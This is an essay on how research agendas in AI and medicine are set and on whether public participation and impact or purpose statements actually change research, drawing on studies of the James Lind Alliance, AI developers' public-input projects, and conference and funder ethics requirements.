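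OpenAI can redirect its research quickly. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline, as researchers found other uses for the machines. OpenAI writes that artificial general intelligence must be democratically governed, and it calls for public debate about where the most capable systems are heading. But it had already set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the public is debating a priority that the company chose. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

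### Well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offered a standard for judging such arrangements in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science well ordered if, among other things, its agenda matches what informed representatives of all points of view would choose after deliberation. The representatives begin with their own preferences. Experts explain what each line of research might discover and how people might use the results. The representatives then learn one another's needs, revise their preferences, and try to agree on which outcomes matter most. If they can't agree, they vote, which can produce the cycles that Condorcet described. Experts then estimate which research is most likely to produce the outcomes the representatives chose.

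Kitcher thinks people can use the imagined result of this conversation to criticise the research agenda they have. He doesn't expect anyone to hold the whole conversation, and he rejects the simpler idea of letting uninformed majorities vote on projects. He and James Flory criticised the medical research agenda this way in *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda* (2004). They argued that when diseases are about equally tractable, each should get a share of research that roughly matches its share of the world's suffering from disease. By that standard, people can see that a disease causing 5% of the suffering and getting 0.5% of the money is underfunded, without convening ideal representatives.

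Critics object that the standard is too idealised to settle harder cases. One laboratory can claim that informed people would want an automated researcher as soon as possible, and a rival can claim that they would forbid it. Nobody can check either claim by asking the representatives, because they are imaginary. Arnon Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own give people a reason to adopt this ideal. Much of the problem is that people value voting partly because it gives them a say, which a hypothetical vote does not.

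A majority might also neglect basic research. Kitcher's representatives learn why scientists find certain questions important, including questions with no practical use, but a father with a sick child could understand number theory well and still rank it last. The best answer is probably that informed representatives would also know how often useful results came from research with no foreseeable use. They could reserve a share of the budget for such work and let researchers choose the topics. That would protect basic research as a category, though the size of the share would still depend on how patient the representatives were.

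### Patients and clinicians choose questions

A procedure used in medicine resembles a small part of Kitcher's. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians form partnerships that agree on ten research priorities, usually for a single condition.

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes how a partnership chooses ten questions for research. The partnership first asks an open question, such as what people would like research to find out about asthma. It merges similar answers and removes questions that reliable, up-to-date reviews have already answered. A public vote reduces the rest to a shortlist of up to 30. At a final workshop, small groups discuss and rank the shortlist, and organisers combine their rankings. The groups then change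 members and start again from the combined order. After up to three rounds, everyone meets to agree on the final ten.

The lists differ considerably from what researchers study. Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with those in British clinical trials from the same period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones. For a broad group that includes exercise, education and psychological therapy, the figures were 59%, 32% and 3%, in a table that was corrected later that year. The 59% probably exaggerates the demand for such treatments because the group also included priorities that named no treatment, a problem that doesn't affect the difference in drugs.

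The partnerships can change what researchers study, but only if somebody pays. The asthma partnership ranked breathing exercises highly, and a funder then paid for a trial of them. In *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, a summary of a student dissertation, Tatum reports that 17% of 525 priorities led to funded research and about 45% led to some kind of follow-up, including the funded research. Questions near the top of a list were more likely to get funding, perhaps because funders followed the rankings or because they already liked those questions.

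Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Funders said that a partnership's top ten priorities were only one of many influences on what research they supported. A patient organisation that led a partnership on Lyme disease could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group because the chronic form of the disease is disputed. Seven years later, no British research had addressed the partnership's priorities.

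Doctors who controlled their own research did better. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that in 2015 a network of specialists in children's emergency care ranked its own research questions without involving patients or families. The network's studies have since addressed most of those questions. The doctors may have chosen questions that were easier to study, but they also didn't need to persuade anyone else to do the work.

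Even a close match between priorities and funding can be weak evidence that patients influenced research. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* compared current studies with the priorities of the childhood cancer partnership, and every study fitted at least one. The top priority, effective and kinder treatments, was the main aim of 289 studies, and research on it had about £94 million in funding. Most researchers who develop cancer treatments would probably have had that aim anyway. A list of priorities gives patients influence only if it is specific enough to exclude some research.

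### The public advises AI developers

AI developers have mostly asked the public how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to prefer replies that fit them. In this study, 1,002 American adults supplied the principles. The group was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

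The researchers didn't simply pick the most popular ones. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement got a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If group A is twice the size of group B, a statement that 98% of A and 70% of B support has 89% support overall but scores only 0.69, so it fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.74, so it passes.

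*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a large group can't impose a principle that many in the smaller group reject. But the smaller group can't get its own principles adopted either. For example, a statement supported by 95% of B and 40% of A scores 0.38. The scoring also gives no special protection to a minority too small to form its own group.

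Participants could change the behaviour of one experimental model, but not the research agenda. The researchers removed a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events, because no constitution could achieve that. Removing it was sensible for the experiment, but it was one of the few statements in which participants asked engineers to build something different.

The new constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions tested, and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. Anthropic later reported that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for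 its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

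The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared replies two at a time, chance would produce 50%. Earlier training on human preferences may also have brought the ranking model closer to the participants, regardless of what the Model Spec says. Where the participants and the model disagreed, researchers and a second automated process drafted changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants could therefore influence the behaviour of OpenAI's models, but they had no vote on the changes, never saw the final proposals and were not asked what OpenAI should research.

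Anthropic came closer to asking about purpose in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users, across 159 countries and 70 languages, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work. Another 14% wanted personal growth or better well-being, and 11% wanted more time for family and leisure. Asked about their worries, 22% mentioned a loss of autonomy or agency.

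Many people first talked about productivity and mentioned their families only after the interviewer asked what the productivity was for. A short questionnaire would have recorded just the first answer. The follow-up question may have uncovered a deeper purpose or prompted people to supply one that sounded better.

The interviews can't represent everyone with a stake in AI, because people who avoid Claude had no chance to take part. About 38,000 participants lived in North America or Western Europe, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Priorities also varied by region. Learning was the main wish of 14% of participants in Central Asia but 8% worldwide, so a developer that followed the overall totals would give learning less weight than the Central Asian participants did.

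Anthropic says the answers inform how it builds Claude and have given it ideas for new research, including a study of whether Claude improves users' lives over time. It has also used the interviews in a report on the economy. Participants therefore had some influence on the company's research into the effects of AI, and perhaps on Claude's behaviour, but Anthropic alone decides which answers to act on.

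### Approval without power

Mona Sloane and three colleagues warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that developers can use participation to make a project look legitimate while keeping control of it, which they call "participation-washing". They also point out that much participation is work. People who label images, for example, help build systems they have no say in. OpenAI's participants did similar work when they ranked replies, because the company released their answers as a dataset for other developers.

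Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, made the underlying point in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the middle rungs people may speak, but officials can ignore them. Only at the sixth rung, partnership, do citizens share in the decision. The four procedures end up on different rungs depending on which decision one looks at:

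| Procedure | Decision that participants shared | Decision that others kept |
|---|---|---|
| James Lind Alliance | Which ten questions matter most | Which studies get money |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which principles an experimental model learns | Which models Anthropic builds and sells |
| OpenAI's survey | None | What the Model Spec says |
| Anthropic's interviews | None | What the answers mean and what to do about them |

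The critique applies well to how OpenAI presented its survey. OpenAI announced that people largely agreed with its Model Spec, but the participants had ranked sample replies without reviewing the document. Someone can prefer most of the replies that a set of rules favours and still object to the rules, or to one company writing them.

OpenAI has a reason to make the final decisions. A person who ranks replies to one political prompt can't see whether allowing such replies would let somebody manipulate millions of voters. That justifies a veto over dangerous changes but not control over every other question, and a company could explain each refusal to the people who proposed the change. Consultation also has some value even if the company doesn't share power, since developers who had never thought about disabled users might learn from it.

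A developer or funder that wanted to share power could start by letting a panel of the people affected decide how to spend a small part of its budget. A comparable body in American medicine, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, funds comparisons of treatments with patients' needs in mind. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* puts the institute's budget at about 1.3% of the funding that goes through the National Institutes of Health. The same review found that large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report how much of their research answers patients' priorities. Funders of machine learning could publish the equivalent figure at little expense, and without it participants can't tell whether funders acted on their priorities.

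### When a purpose becomes a test of loyalty

People who gain real power over purposes can also misuse it. Gupta names ideological capture as a risk. In the worst case, people who share one political or moral doctrine take over the framework and use it to exclude everyone else.

A review committee can narrow the range of accepted purposes without anyone intending it. At first, reviewers might ask only whether a Purpose Statement is clear. Then they start to favour purposes they admire, and applicants copy the wording of statements that succeeded. Researchers who disagree stop applying or hide their views. The committee then sees only agreement and concludes that the field has reached a consensus.

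The definition of "agency" is broad enough that reviewers could reject projects because of their own values and still say they were applying it. One reviewer might reject a tutor for a religious school because the pupils' parents chose the school. Another might reject a tool for small businesses because it helps individuals get ahead without changing the economy.

Universities and governments have already used declared purposes as filters. In 2018 and 2019, a life sciences hiring committee at the University of California, Berkeley, first assessed 893 qualified applicants only on their contributions to diversity, equity and inclusion, and advanced 214. Supporters wanted colleagues who would teach and mentor a wider range of students, while critics considered it a political test. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, under a government with very different views, began ending grants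 that it said no longer fitted its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. Anyone who designs a purpose framework should therefore assume that people who oppose their views may one day control it.

A right of appeal would give rejected researchers some protection if the appeal panel had not written the framework. The panel could check whether reviewers had found a fault in the project's mechanism or test, or had only disliked the people it would help. Appeals do nothing for researchers who never applied. A funder could look for wider bias by sending reviewers two statements that describe the same tutor and trial, one for a trade union's courses and one for a religious college. If the scores regularly differed, the reviewers would be judging the beneficiaries.

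Expiry dates shift the burden of proof to a framework's supporters. A framework that lapsed after five years would need fresh support, whereas a permanent one stays in force until its critics organise a majority against it. But the most committed people tend to turn up for a renewal vote, so a group that had captured the framework might easily renew it unless the vote included people chosen at random.

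Rival frameworks probably offer the best protection, because a researcher who loses under one can turn to another. Anyone with a connection to a topic can start a James Lind Alliance partnership, for example, so the Lyme disease patients could draw up their list even though some clinical researchers seemed to think the exercise shouldn't be happening. But the patients had no funder who shared their view. Rival frameworks also need rival funders, who must be independent of the people they might offend. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* notes that the Alliance bars commercial funding for its partnerships to guard against commercial influence.

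Published dissent makes capture easier to notice. A committee could print minority objections beside its framework and let dissenters stay anonymous if they fear for their careers. Huang and colleagues went further and released the participants' anonymised votes, so a critic can change the cut-off and see which principles would enter or leave the constitution. Few committees that rank research proposals let outsiders do this.

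All of these protections work better when the framework governs fewer decisions. If reviewers may reject a statement for being vague, untestable or dangerous, but not for serving people they care little about, a faction has less to gain by taking control. The drawback is that a field with this rule would have to fund some projects whose purposes most of its members consider trivial.

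## Whether written statements of purpose change research

Arguments about who may judge a Purpose Statement matter only if writing one changes what researchers do. Nobody appears to have tested this, but machine learning conferences and research funders have required similar documents. In most of them, researchers describe how their work could affect society but don't have to name beneficiaries or a failure mode. These requirements are the closest available test of Gupta's proposal, though an imperfect one.

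### A required section in every paper

In 2020, NeurIPS told all authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. Reviewers could refer a paper to ethics experts, but the conference couldn't reject it on ethical grounds alone.

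Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed 10% of them as opting out. The rate was 25% for theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. Unusually, some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

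The requirement changed what authors wrote. Among the influential papers from 2008 to 2019 that Birhane and colleagues coded, 98% didn't mention possible harm. In 2020, 80% of the statements contained a synonym for "negative". The samples differ, and counting words doesn't separate careful discussions of harm from passing mentions, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

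Authors still wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative", and synonyms for "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms for "limitation". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They found that some authors left out harms or said there were none, but didn't count how many. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness or reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and effects on labour in only 6%.

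Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of this to weak incentives, since authors had to write something but didn't have to write it well. They also suggest that some authors confused the section with the impact statements in grant applications, which usually emphasise benefits.

### What remained when the section became optional

NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021 and gave authors a checklist with the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could omit this discussion without risking rejection. If they included it, it now counted towards the page limit, although they got an extra page. At the same time, the conference gained the power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

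Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a statement in 32.9% of that year's papers. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", then checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without one and found no missed discussion. That sample is too small to be conclusive. If a tenth of those papers had discussed their impact in other words, a random dozen would still include none of them more than a quarter of the time. Even so, the fall from about 90% to about a third suggests that most authors had written the section because they had to.

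Liu and colleagues then coded 231 of the statements. Although NeurIPS had asked about harm, 36% discussed benefits, usually alongside harms. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five statements (2.2%) described one that the authors had already used. In one of the five, the authors had reduced the computing power their method needed, which they may well have wanted to do anyway. Other authors passed responsibility to users or to their whole subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods in general can have problems with fairness and privacy, but that its own work added no new ones.

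Authors offered more changes when ethics experts reviewed their papers. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. One team promised to replace a retracted image dataset, which is a change to the research itself. But the experts recommended adding material in 67% of their reviews and removing it in only 6%, so most of the changes they asked for were to the text. The conference checked that authors had made the changes only when it had accepted a paper on that condition.

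The rules in 2026 still concentrate on harm. NeurIPS continues to use a checklist. ICML exempts position papers from the Impact Statement it requires of other papers, because a position paper should explain its own impact, so Gupta didn't have to write one. ICML asks main-track reviewers whether authors have adequately discussed limitations and possible harm to society, and tells them to reward authors who are open about both. A paper with unaddressed ethical considerations can't get either of the two highest ratings. Reviewers also judge whether the problem is important and whether others might use the work, but the form has no question about who is supposed to benefit.

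### After the reviewer has gone

Authors have a reason to promise changes while a reviewer can still raise their score. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors do afterwards. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers there flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, and 1,857 of these ended in rejection or withdrawal. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 and compared them with the originals:

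| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing information that identified people, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions in their replies to reviewers, then left them out of the next version. Only three of the 25 invited authors gave interviews, too few to represent the field. One called peer review "really about an editorial process".

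The 17% doesn't measure the effect of a flag, because there was no comparison group of similar unflagged papers to show how many of the 76 teams would have made the same changes anyway. The sample also leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, which may be the cases where a flag mattered most. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the team was right to change nothing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that researchers usually redirect their work when somebody points out a problem.

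Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. They also recommend that conferences review a project's ethics before the authors collect data and run experiments.

### A review that holds back the grant

An institute at Stanford University that funds AI research agreed not to release grant money until applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed the review and describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

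Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, usually about a page for a small grant. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then state principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named risks but argued that those risks were unlikely. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each of these, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. The panel can approve a project, ask for a written reply or a meeting, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

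One proposal was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers and whose data the system would learn from. It also said that a tutor trained to keep pupils engaged for a long time might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. Before they had the money to build the tutor, the researchers committed to designing it for a classroom with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups and consulting experts on fairness in education. These commitments affected the tutor's design.

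The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 replied. In 58% of the responses, researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and this rose to 67% in responses from those who had to revise. Everyone was willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed the first time would do so only if required.

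Interviews with 16 of the researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change to their project, and one of their teams was considering making privacy its main research question. Six expected the review to influence later decisions, and five saw no effect on their design. The remaining researcher thought the panel's advice could have changed the project, but the advice concerned data the team had already collected.

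The researchers reported all of this themselves, to colleagues at their own university. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't know how much the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand. Some had applied because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The panel also accepted some weak commitments. A team that wanted to detect stress at work acknowledged that repressive employers might use its method. After two rounds of comments and a meeting, the team promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper it published. The promise might influence other researchers, but it didn't require any change to the device.

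The US National Science Foundation has tied funding to statements about society on a much larger scale. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), it judges applications on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts". Applicants therefore have to think about society before they start, and they can lose the grant if they answer poorly. But funders tend to word such criteria in terms of public benefit and the needs of society, which can reward optimism and gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Researchers also dispute whether peer reviewers are suited to judging effects on society.

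### Timing, readers and penalties

These requirements differ in when they apply, who responds to the researchers and what a poor answer costs:

| Requirement | Timing | Who responds | Possible cost | Evidence that research changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS section, 2020 | After most of the work | Reviewers, and ethics experts if a reviewer flags the paper | No rejection on ethical grounds alone | Unknown |
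| NeurIPS checklist, 2021 | After most of the work | The same | Rejection, in rare cases | 5 of 231 statements described a remedy already in use |
| ICLR ethics flags | After most of the work | Usually one reviewer of several | A lower score at that conference | 76 of 446 later versions |
| Stanford's review | Before funding | At least two panel members | A delayed or lost grant | 4 of 16 researchers named a change |
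| NSF criterion | Before funding | Peer reviewers | A lost grant | Unknown |

The evidence that Stanford's arrangement works best is weaker than it seems. The 58% who reported some influence can't be compared with the 17% at ICLR, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers themselves. The four researchers who named a concrete change are a closer match, but they are 25% of only 16 people interviewed, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. The samples also differ, since two thirds of the projects in the interviews had passed without revision, while every paper in the ICLR sample had drawn an objection.

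There is some evidence for each of the three differences. The case of the Stanford researcher whose data collection was over shows why timing matters. Expert readers also contributed, since panel members raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, including most of those they passed. The fall in statements at NeurIPS in 2021 suggests many researchers won't do this work unless they have to. But Stanford introduced early review, expert readers and the threat to funding together, so its experience can't show which of them a Purpose Statement would need.

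### What a falsifiable failure mode would add

Many impact statements contain warnings that nobody can check, for example that malicious people might misuse a method. A falsifiable failure mode, like the one in the sample statement for the mathematics tutor, would be better.

The advantage disappears if authors write the statement when they submit the paper, because they can choose a failure they already know didn't happen. A funder could prevent this by keeping a dated copy from before the project began. Researchers could still revise the statement when the work led somewhere unexpected, as long as the earlier version stayed on file.

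A reader who knows the subject would also have to judge whether the test was demanding enough. For example, a team could promise to withdraw its claim if pupils with the tutor did worse than pupils who had no mathematics lessons. The claim would be falsifiable, but almost any tutor would pass. Stanford's early applicants argued that their risks were unlikely, which suggests that some researchers would choose such weak tests unless somebody objected.

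Cutting off every project that failed its own test would give researchers a strong reason to set easy tests. It would be better for funders to withhold money from teams that didn't run the test or didn't report the result, and to treat an honest failure as a useful finding. Stanford planned to revisit each statement with the researchers' annual report, which would be a natural time to ask for results.

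Requiring theoretical papers to name beneficiaries would probably produce more statements that read "Not applicable". If understanding counts as a purpose, a mathematician could instead name a counterexample to the theorem as the failure mode. Liu and colleagues also warn that authors who write that the effects of their work are beyond their control may come to believe more firmly that they aren't responsible for them, which means a badly designed form could be worse than having no form.

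### A trial with a comparison group

ICML requires the claims in position papers to be falsifiable, and the claim that Purpose Statements would change research is one that a funder could test. Once it had decided which projects to support, but before releasing any money, it could assign them at random to three groups:

- The first group writes a plan for storing its data, about as long as a Purpose Statement, so that all three groups do the same amount of paperwork.
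- The second group writes a Purpose Statement and knows that nobody will assess it.
- The third group writes a Purpose Statement, answers comments from two experts, and receives the last tenth of its grant only after it reports the result of its own test.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of writing alone. Comparing the second and third would show the combined effect of the readers and the money, and a fourth group with readers but no money at stake could separate the two effects. Assigning projects to groups after the funding decision matters because researchers who already care about purpose might otherwise be more likely to apply or to win.

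Two years later, assessors who didn't know which group a project belonged to would compare its original proposal with what the team did. They would look at the data the team collected, the people it tested the system with and what it released, but not at the statement. The main outcome would be the share of projects whose teams had substantially changed the design to serve the people it was meant to help. Counting the teams that ran a test wouldn't be enough, because the third group would be paid to run one. The first group would show how often designs change anyway, which the ICLR study couldn't show.

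If 17% of the first group made such a change, the funder would need about 100 projects per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 34%. It would need about 265 per group to detect a rise to 27%. Stanford reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, so even the smaller trial would take more than seven years at that rate. A national funder or a group of universities could run it sooner.

Changing a project's design might still not help anyone. In the tutoring projects, outside evaluators could give all the pupils the same unseen test some weeks after they lose access to the tutors. If the third group changed its designs more often but its pupils learned no more, the statements would have altered the research without serving its purpose. The funder should also record the hours researchers spent on the statements, the projects they abandoned, and how often teams departed from their plans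 to pursue an unexpected result. If teams did this much less often in the groups with Purpose Statements, defenders of free inquiry would have evidence for their main worry.

This trial would cover only projects the funder had already chosen, so it couldn't show whether Purpose Statements change a field's research agenda. To test that, a funder could require the statements in a random half of its calls for proposals. Assessors who saw only the technical plans would compare the questions applicants chose to study. Most funders issue few calls on any one subject, so such a trial would detect only a large shift.
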